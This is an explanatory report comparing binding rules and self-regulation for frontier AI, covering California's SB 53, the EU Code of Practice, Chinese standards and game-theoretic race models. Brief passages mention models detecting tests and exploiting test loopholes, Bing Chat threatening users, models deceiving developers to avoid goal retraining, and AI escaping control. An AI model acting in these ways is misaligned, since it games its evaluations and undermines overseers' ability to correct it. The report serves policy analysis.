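# Binding safety standards or industry self-regulation for frontier AI, and what company safety scorecards show

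## Frontier AI risk and what makes a safety standard binding

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other jobs, while earlier AI systems mostly did one. Governments and companies have disagreed over who should set safety requirements for these models since 2023, when world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the models' safety. One option is a binding standard, a safety requirement backed by law, with a public authority able to impose a consequence for breach. Another is self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and may change the rules themselves, alone or through an industry body. Co-regulation lies between the two. Companies or private bodies write or check the rules, and the law makes them enforceable. Outside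 organisations have also begun to grade the companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known scorecard, is a recurring report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. An expert panel grades AI companies from A to F.

### The risks and the companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley meeting, describes how frontier models can supply information about making biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is hard to judge how far material obstacles still stop people who have the information.

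The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminals and groups associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That evidence ends in December 2025 and quickly became dated. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks on those flaws without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50.

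The most speculative danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were getting better at working autonomously. They also found that models more often detect when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in tests. This matters for most of the rules discussed below, because they rely on tests.

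California's SB 53 (2025) gives the same dangers a legal definition. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

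The Index for summer 2026 covers nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese; and Mistral is French. Most arguments about frontier rules concern these nine, although other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, have also published safety policies for frontier models.

### Frameworks, thresholds, tests and system cards

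A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company first works out how a model might contribute to a disaster, then sets a threshold at the level of capability that would make this possible. If tests show that a model has reached or come close to the threshold, the framework requires the company to strengthen its safeguards by tightening security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run) and further limiting what users can get the model to do. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing the model if the safeguards are not ready.

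METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. In OpenAI's version of that date, a model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it could give a person with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. It reached the higher "Critical" threshold when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human once someone had connected it to the equipment. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model at High, and while still developing a model at Critical. Whether a model reaches a threshold like High depends largely on how the company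 interprets "meaningful". Most companies use similar wording rather than numbers, but xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely instead on scores in standard tests.

Companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. Some tests are sets of hard questions written by biologists or security specialists. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps a novice. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. Competent testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Even so, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Bengio and colleagues point out that test conditions differ from real use, and that testers who find no serious flaw may only have lacked the time or access to find one.

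The company publishes the results in a system card, a document released with a model that covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. For most outsiders, the system card is the main evidence that a framework has affected a particular model.

### Four questions about a rule

How tightly a safety standard holds a company depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who writes the rule, and who may change it?
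2. What does the rule demand?
3. Who checks compliance?
4. What follows a breach?

A rule may require disclosure, which a company satisfies by publishing something. It may require a management process, in which the company must continually look for risks and decide how to treat them but chooses its own measures. It may require a measured result, such as a maximum failure rate in a test, or it may ban something outright. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for the management process. They think guardrails work on roads but that their regulatory equivalent is unrealistic for AI, where a flexible leash will serve better. They add that a leash protects other people only while a human holds it firmly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes an even looser approach, in which each company interprets a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure"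 for itself. Some writers call this performance-based regulation because it sets a goal, but it does not require a measured result unless it includes a way to measure whether the goal is met.

A company's own staff, a firm it hires, or a public inspector may check whether it meets a safety standard. An independent audit is done by a body that the company does not control and whose findings it cannot suppress. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks, so outsiders must rely on what the companies choose to publish.

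Under the definition given at the start, a standard is binding only if a public authority can impose a consequence, so the answer to the fourth question determines whether it binds. The answers to the other questions determine how useful a binding standard is.

Existing arrangements range from a company's promise to something close to a government licence. OpenAI's framework is a company promise, while the commitments the White House obtained in 2023 were pledges to a government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts eight of these commitments and 16 companies that eventually signed. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is an example of co-regulation, since each signatory sets its own risk levels following a common pattern and a statute, the EU AI Act, backs the code. SB 53 is in part a disclosure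 law, because it requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model.

Under licensing, a company could not release a model until an authority permitted it. The nearest American example came in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Export control generally works through licences, but an order to withdraw a model already on the market is closer to a ban than to a permit.

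| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | What it demands | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise: OpenAI's framework | The company | Tests, then safeguards above a threshold | The company | Criticism |
| Pledge to a government: White House commitments | The White House and the companies | Eight broad undertakings, such as outside testing and protection of model weights | Nobody in particular | No penalty |
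| Co-regulation: EU Code of Practice | A common code, which each signatory fills in | A risk-management process | The European Commission, as enforcer of the AI Act | Consequences under the Act, not under the Code |
| Disclosure law: California's transparency reports | The state legislature | Publication | The state Attorney General, who may sue | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
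| Licence or ban: the Commerce Department's order | The federal government | Withdrawal of the model | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export-control law |

A mandatory rule can still be weak, so the table is not a ranking from lax to strict. SB 53 requires a developer to publish, among other things, a model's release date, the languages it supports and a way for people to get in touch. The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is a more important requirement, but it can comply with that clause by reporting the results even if they are alarming.

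Amendments can also weaken a bill while leaving it mandatory. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version of the bill that required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The enacted text has no such requirement. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

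Voluntary rules can be strict. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained conditions for halting a model's development, which costs a company far more than publishing a report. In its framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The weakness of such promises is that the company that made them can change them. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

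### Four hard cases

SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework is binding because the Attorney General can sue a company that departs from it. Each company still largely decides how strict its framework is. It must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and eight other matters, but the law doesn't let any official reject a threshold as too high. The company may also raise a threshold later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

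A company that fears lawsuits may even have a reason to promise less, because a precise promise is easier to breach than a vague one. A defender of management-based regulation could reply that only the company knows its models well enough to choose the measures, and that publication lets people compare a lax framework with those of other companies. This reply has some force, but it depends on someone outside the company who can judge, and it is not obvious who that is. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, so the company keeps much of the control over a rule meant to bind it.

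The EU's Code of Practice is hard to classify as either law or self-regulation, because signing it is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with a statute. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The AI Act's duties apply to developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign. Signatories gain a recognised way of showing that they meet those duties, while other developers have to show it by some other means. Departing from a measure in the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act.

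How much choice this leaves depends largely on the regulator. If officials use the Code to interpret the Act, a company that doesn't sign will have to provide extra proof and will gain little freedom. The Code also imposes substantive requirements. According to the passages METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, though each signatory decides where to set them.

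Consumer-protection law in many countries forbids businesses to mislead the public, so a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may also end up in court. SB 53 applies a similar rule specifically to frontier AI. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the larger developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

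To win such a case, an authority must prove that the company misdescribed its conduct, but not that the conduct was dangerous. A company that promised nothing cannot be held liable this way, and a company that openly withdraws its promise before acting against it usually cannot be either. It is also hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments were often worded so loosely that the steps needed to fulfil them were unclear. The promise therefore remains self-regulation, but the duty to be truthful about it is a binding standard, in effect a disclosure rule. The rule's weakness is that outsiders seldom learn that a statement about internal testing was false until an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.

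China is the most awkward of these cases because the official label "national standard" is misleading. National standards can be either mandatory (coded GB) or recommended (GB/T), as the newsletter Geopolitechs explains. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, lists four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025. Only one, on labelling AI-made content, is mandatory. The main safety standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is classed as recommended in a commercial catalogue.

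That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is nevertheless worded as a set of requirements, with numerical limits of a kind that few AI rules anywhere include. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must sample the source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk.

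The standard gets its force from binding rules. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Measures state this duty in general terms, and the standard supplies the tests. Its stated purposes are to support filing and registration and to serve as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. A provider could in principle satisfy the authorities in some other way, but officials reviewing a filing presumably use the state's own standard, and a provider that fails it would have to persuade them to accept a different test.

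Judged by the four questions, the recommended Chinese standard looks stricter than many laws. State bodies wrote it with companies it governs, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. It requires measured results. Providers test themselves, with officials and third-party evaluators as a further check. Breaching the standard carries no set penalty of its own, but it can put a provider's filing at risk. To the extent that a service cannot open to the public without a filing, the standard works as part of a licence. This structure is close to the EU's, which combines a binding duty with a nominally optional method, though the Chinese regulator has a stronger means of enforcement.

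It is uncertain how much effect the standard will have. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given the cutthroat competition and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Some of the risks named there, such as algorithmic bias and the leaking of personal information, are familiar everywhere, while others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. A provider could pass a strict test for such risks with a model that was very good at helping people attack computer networks.

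### What it would mean to address risk better

Judging whether law or self-regulation better addresses risk requires a measure of success. The obvious measure is a reduction in the number of people hurt by AI-assisted attacks, accidents or systems out of control, but this is very hard to observe. Catastrophes on the scale that SB 53 defines would be rare under almost any regime, so a decade without one could be due to good rules, harmless models or luck. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect companies' practices, let alone harm.

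Improvements in the reliability of safeguards are easier to observe than reductions in harm. One can check whether a company tests its models before release, whether the tests measure what the company claims, and whether it actually strengthens protections when a model crosses a threshold. This evidence is available years before any statistics on harm could be. It is still a proxy, because a company may become very reliable at practices that matter little.

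Either kind of success must be weighed against its drawbacks. A ban on new frontier models would prevent the attacks that criminals might carry out with them, but it would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding the flaws those attacks would exploit. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The better regime would therefore reduce harm, make safeguards more dependable, or both, with an acceptable level of expense, delay and lost benefits. People will disagree about what is acceptable, and the companies' frameworks offer little basis for that debate because they typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

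## Does competition make voluntary restraint fail?

The main argument for binding standards does not assume that AI companies are reckless. It tries to show that even cautious people, once they run competing companies, will take too little care:

1. Safety costs time. A company that tests a model for longer, or holds it back until the safeguards are ready, releases it later.
2. Rivals gain when one company slows down, because customers and investors go to whoever has the better model now.
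3. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders, who neither own the company nor buy from it.
4. Companies that decide for themselves will therefore take less care than society would want.

Time spent on safety is only partly time lost to rivals. Customers want a model that does what they ask and nothing else, so some safety work improves the product and would happen anyway. How much rivals gain also depends on what a lead is worth. A company that comes second loses little if customers can easily switch to a better model three months later, but far more if the first company to reach some level of capability takes most of the market.

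The claim about outsiders is the strongest. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Take a hypothetical safeguard that costs a company $40 million in delay and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million in expected damage, so it is worth having. But a company that would bear only 30% of the damage saves itself just $30 million, so it does better financially to skip the safeguard. This incentive exists even without rivals, so AI companies that trusted one another completely would still tend to agree on the level of care that suited them, which may be well below what suits the public.

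### One table, two games

A simple game between two companies shows what competition adds. Each company chooses to be careful or fast, and the table shows what it earns for each combination of its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company is fast** | 4 | 1 |

Going fast earns a company 4 rather than 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival is fast. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises beforehand changes nothing, since each company would still earn more by breaking its promise.

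Suppose a fast company has probability p of being caught and having to pay a penalty F. Going fast then costs it pF on average. Because speed gains a company exactly 1 whatever its rival does, the penalty changes its choice only if pF exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is one in four, F has to exceed 4, which is more than a company earns even when it alone goes fast. A penalty of 2 would change nothing. The penalty has to be large enough relative to the gain from speed, and California's $1 million maximum is small for the largest developers. A penalty imposed through a contract or by an industry body would work as well as one imposed by a state, if it were actually collected.

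If the lone fast company's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a company facing a careful rival earns 3 by being careful and only 2 by going fast. Once both are careful, neither wants to change. Against a fast rival, a company still does better to go fast, so both going fast is also stable. Which outcome occurs depends on what each company expects of the other. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, it earns 3q on average by being careful and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, by going fast. Care is better when q is above one half. In this game, usually called a stag hunt, trust may be enough to keep both companies careful, as may an inspector who can show each company what the other is doing but has no power to fine either.

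Much of the dispute over law and self-regulation is therefore about one number in the table, and what the companies say about it is poor evidence. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of frontier AI, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The companies might be in a stag hunt and looking for reassurance, but in both games a company earns more when its rival is careful, so an executive who intended to race would also have a reason to praise restraint. A step that requires some sacrifice, such as letting outsiders watch unreleased models, would be better evidence.

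### How dangerous does the race have to be?

Formal models replace the invented payoffs with assumptions about speed, risk and prizes. They show which conditions lead to which game, but they can't show which game the AI companies are playing, because there is little data on the race to fit the models to.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. Teams also mind losing, to a degree the model calls "enmity". At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

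A team that cuts precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. Suppose that no team knows how capable it is, and that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If teams mind losing as much as the formulas allow, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The danger in this example arises because teams hate to lose and can win by cutting precautions, and either factor may be weaker in practice.

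Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race calls for regulation. In their model, teams need many rounds of work to reach a large prize. A safe team gives up some of its payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team keeps that payoff and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses its winnings. Over time, teams copy whoever is doing well.

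When the prize is near and large, two unsafe teams do better as a group than two safe teams if s(1 − p) is greater than 1, because they collect the prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p. This means p must be below 1 − 1/s. Copying leads the teams to safe behaviour only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). For a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams race and are better off for it. Above 78%, they are careful voluntarily. Between the two, they race although they would all gain from being careful, and Han and colleagues want regulation to push teams towards safety only in this range.

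The band contains both games above. Under the model's payoffs, ignoring the small earnings from each round, an unsafe team gains against a safe one only while p is below about 67%. Within the band, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma up to that point. From 67% to 78% they are in a stag hunt, where mutual care would be stable if they could reach it, but copying tends to lead them back to racing. The band grows with more teams because at least one is more likely to cut corners and win. When the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more than speed, and safe teams prevail. Han and colleagues find some cases there in which more risk-taking would make the teams better off.

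The model measures welfare by the average payoff of the racing teams and leaves out harm to anyone else, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Including the public would lower the level of risk at which regulation is worthwhile. The thresholds therefore shouldn't be read as advice on how much danger to tolerate.

The more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh lets two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. At low risk, two firms that start level with safety research cannot agree to keep to its pace, because either would earn more by racing. At high risk, racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not. At intermediate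 risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the stag hunt.

In one example of the intermediate case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. If the rival responded by slowing down too, both would do better than by racing.

Fear of disaster can thus partly restrain firms, as a regulator would, but "low risk" in this model means low relative to what the firms gain by racing. A chance of catastrophe too small to restrain two companies could still be far too large for everyone else. In the model, the leader also never waits for safety research to catch up if it starts far behind.

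In most of the models, adding competitors raises the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which extra teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

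### Can a promise hold without a penalty?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to the earlier race model. Two teams may agree to be safe before they start. If a team agrees and then cuts corners, either the other team or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses the pledge can race without punishment.

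Punishing every unsafe team, whether or not it made a safety pledge, suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. With pledges, openly unsafe teams dominate at low risk. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams pledge, keep their word and punish teams that break their pledges. Other teams can't exploit them by refusing to pledge, because they race too when they have no agreement. However, some teams that break their pledges survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them.

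In this model, teams choose whether to make the pledge, but it binds them once they do. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce it. This arrangement is closer to co-regulation than to a safety framework, which a company can weaken, as several have done with their pause commitments. The result supports letting companies decide whether to sign a pledge, but gives little support to making compliance optional.

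The case for unenforced promises is stronger when the game is repeated. In the first game, suppose each company is careful as long as the other is, and goes fast for good after any breach. A company that cheats then earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. It will not cheat if it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. Fudenberg and Koh show that the same kind of threat can sustain restraint in their model, provided permanent restraint is worth at least as much to each firm as a permanent race.

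Such a threat works only if breaches are detected quickly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. A longer delay before detection lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and at intermediate risk restraint fails once the delay passes a certain length. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

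This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes the race more dangerous. In their example with two teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams learn how capable they are. Weak teams learn that they need to take risks to win, and strong teams learn that a rival is close behind. But the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't respond to a breach. Where companies can respond, it probably makes most sense for outsiders to verify whether each company keeps to the agreed limits, without publishing exactly how far it has got.

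*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the least encouraging model for voluntary restraint. Three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The model starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research and reach the end point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If only one company kept to the rule's pace, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three companies to the rule.

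In Gan's equations, companies race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds to the industry, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. Together, these mean a company will accept another month of delay only if it removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Making each company count all the danger from its own research, with the prize still in place, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing only the prize for speed would lower it to 12%.

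These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and set how strongly the prize motivates companies so that the model produces that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it only to about 4%, and the prize explains less of the gap. Below about 12%, no setting reproduces the assumed race, although companies might still race at some other pace. Surveys of AI researchers on a broader question give medians of 5% to 10%. Each company in Gan's model also picks one research share and sticks to it, which rules out the "I will if you will" promises that succeed in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

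Even so, the model raises a problem for binding standards as well as for promises. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. Gan points out that making it law would still let each company choose its own pace. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing companies would divert computing power from customers and put 75% of their total into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Adding a common rule on pace would lower that chance to 4%. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code sets such a rule, so the race argument supports them less than their defenders might hope.

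### What could make care pay

Supporters of self-regulation reply that the table leaves out much of what a company could lose by being careless. Reputation, customers, courts and employees may all lower the payoff from sprinting alone, perhaps enough to turn the first game into the second.

Customers are the best-studied of these. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in the supplier's position. Customers also notice some dangers more easily than others. A bank will drop a chatbot that insults people,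 but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it has little commercial reason to ask. Reputation has the same weakness, because a company can earn it only through safety work that outsiders can see.

Liability deals with the externality more directly. If the company in the opening example had to pay for all the damage from an accident, it would buy the $40 million safeguard. Gan's figure of 33% suggests that this could help a great deal even if the race continued, although his model includes only the AI companies' own losses. But victims have to prove which model contributed to the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have. Liability therefore probably works best for moderate, traceable harms and worst for the catastrophes that the race argument is mainly about. It is also a form of law, so it supports self-regulation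 only in the narrow sense that no official has to write a safety rule in advance.

Employees can refuse to work on a reckless project or leave for a rival, which is a serious threat when few people have their skills. But 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 statement, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, that urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. This suggests that they doubt their own leverage is enough.

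### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a binding rule is that it applies only to companies within a government's reach. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes the usual picture of the race, sums up the worry as the belief that if we don't build it, they will. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful to him.

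The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the objection. Suppose only one of the two companies faces the expected penalty of 2 for going fast. That company now goes carefully and earns 0, while its foreign rival goes fast and earns 4. Without the law, both would have earned 1. The home country gains some safety, but its company falls behind the foreign rival.

In the stag hunt, the same law has the opposite effect. The foreign company can now count on its rival to be careful, so it gets 3 by being careful too and only 2 by going fast. One country's law would reassure the other side in a way that a promise could not. The objection is therefore strong only if a company does better by going fast when its rival is careful, which again depends on the payoff for that choice in the table.

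The objection about Chinese competition also counts against voluntary restraint at least as much as against law. An American company that slows down leaves its Chinese rivals just as free whether it is following its own framework or a statute. The objection is to slowing down alone. A law can reach a little further than a promise because a government may apply it to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based, as the EU does with its AI Act. Applying a law through market access doesn't reach developers that stay out of the market, or models that a company uses only internally.

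The players in this game could also be governments. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players and describes this as consistent with the current contest between the United States and China, though it notes that private companies and smaller states may be players too. Fudenberg and Koh also think their results might apply to the two countries. If they do, the main difficulty becomes the delay before one side notices the other's progress. Rival companies in one country can admit the same evaluator, but rival states would first have to agree on whom to let into their laboratories.

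## Who knows enough to write the rules?

Even a government that could make every rival company obey would have to decide what to require, and the main case for self-regulation starts from the difficulty of that decision. The people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Those companies' methods change within months, while a statute can take years to pass and years more to amend. There is also no agreed way to measure how safe a model is. A legislature that wrote detailed requirements today would therefore get some of them wrong, keep them after they were out of date, and burden small developers and those who publish their models for anyone to use. Supporters of self-regulation conclude that companies should write the rules, because they can correct them quickly.

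Some of the largest companies no longer fully accept that conclusion. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy paper of June 2026, calls for more than voluntary commitments and company policies. In the same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) described frontier AI as too fast for "traditional bureaucracy", but proposed an industry-funded, federally supervised body that could bind companies. The libertarian Cato Institute stays closer to self-regulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (2026), it favors flexible standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies are usually free to ignore, over top-down mandates. Some people thus use claims about knowledge, speed and cost to argue against binding rules, while others use the same claims to argue for letting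 industry help write them.

### What companies know and what they disclose

Companies know more about their models than outsiders do, because they watch them develop during training, see which experiments fail and can test versions that outsiders never use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want any frontier law to cover the largest developers, but they expect the public to depend on those developers for information for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent testers. A regulator who knows too little can also write harmful rules. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule against developers using any racial data. A model can still infer race from postcodes, and the ban may stop the developer from noticing.

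But companies also control what everyone else learns. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on their causes. Companies may even have reason to avoid finding out. The paper quotes legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later implicate the company in court. Unless a law requires records, a cautious company may learn less about its own product than it could.

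An engineer who knows how a model works can estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail, but has no special authority on what chance is acceptable to people who never agreed to bear the risk. Companies' technical knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult them on how to meet a safety target, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the target.

Governments can buy expertise, though it is expensive. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that the US Congress could in theory let a public agency pay such salaries, charge the industry for them and skip the slowest procedures. But he objects that Congress has never given a direct regulator these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to private bodies under public supervision. This argument is about American politics and would carry less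 weight in a country that pays its specialists differently. Even an expert inspector can learn little about an unreleased model unless the company provides access, and only a law can make an unwilling company do so.

### When the technology outruns the rule

The best evidence for the speed argument comes from California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Both models also did better when they used more computing power to answer, which a training threshold doesn't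 count.

The threshold had been a reasonable choice at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when capability depended mostly on the scale of training, regulators could track chips and electricity and roughly predict a new model's abilities. Once capability comes from elsewhere, the amount of computing power used in training is a misleading guide to it and hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it uses to generate training data, or count part of the training twice if the first attempt crashed. A company could choose whichever answer kept its model just under the threshold.

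A law can avoid part of this problem by fixing the duty and letting a regulator adjust the threshold at which it applies. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds without new legislation. But updating a threshold doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The obvious alternative is to apply the law only to models with dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

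Company rules can certainly change faster than statutes. They can also get weaker faster, as the pause commitments of four leading developers did.

### Acting without a measure of safety

The most serious obstacle to a detailed rule is the lack of an agreed measure of safety. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study of benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A legal minimum score on such a test would therefore mostly reward capability rather than safety. Researchers also disagree about what the more worrying experiments mean. In some, models deceived their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, but researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory.

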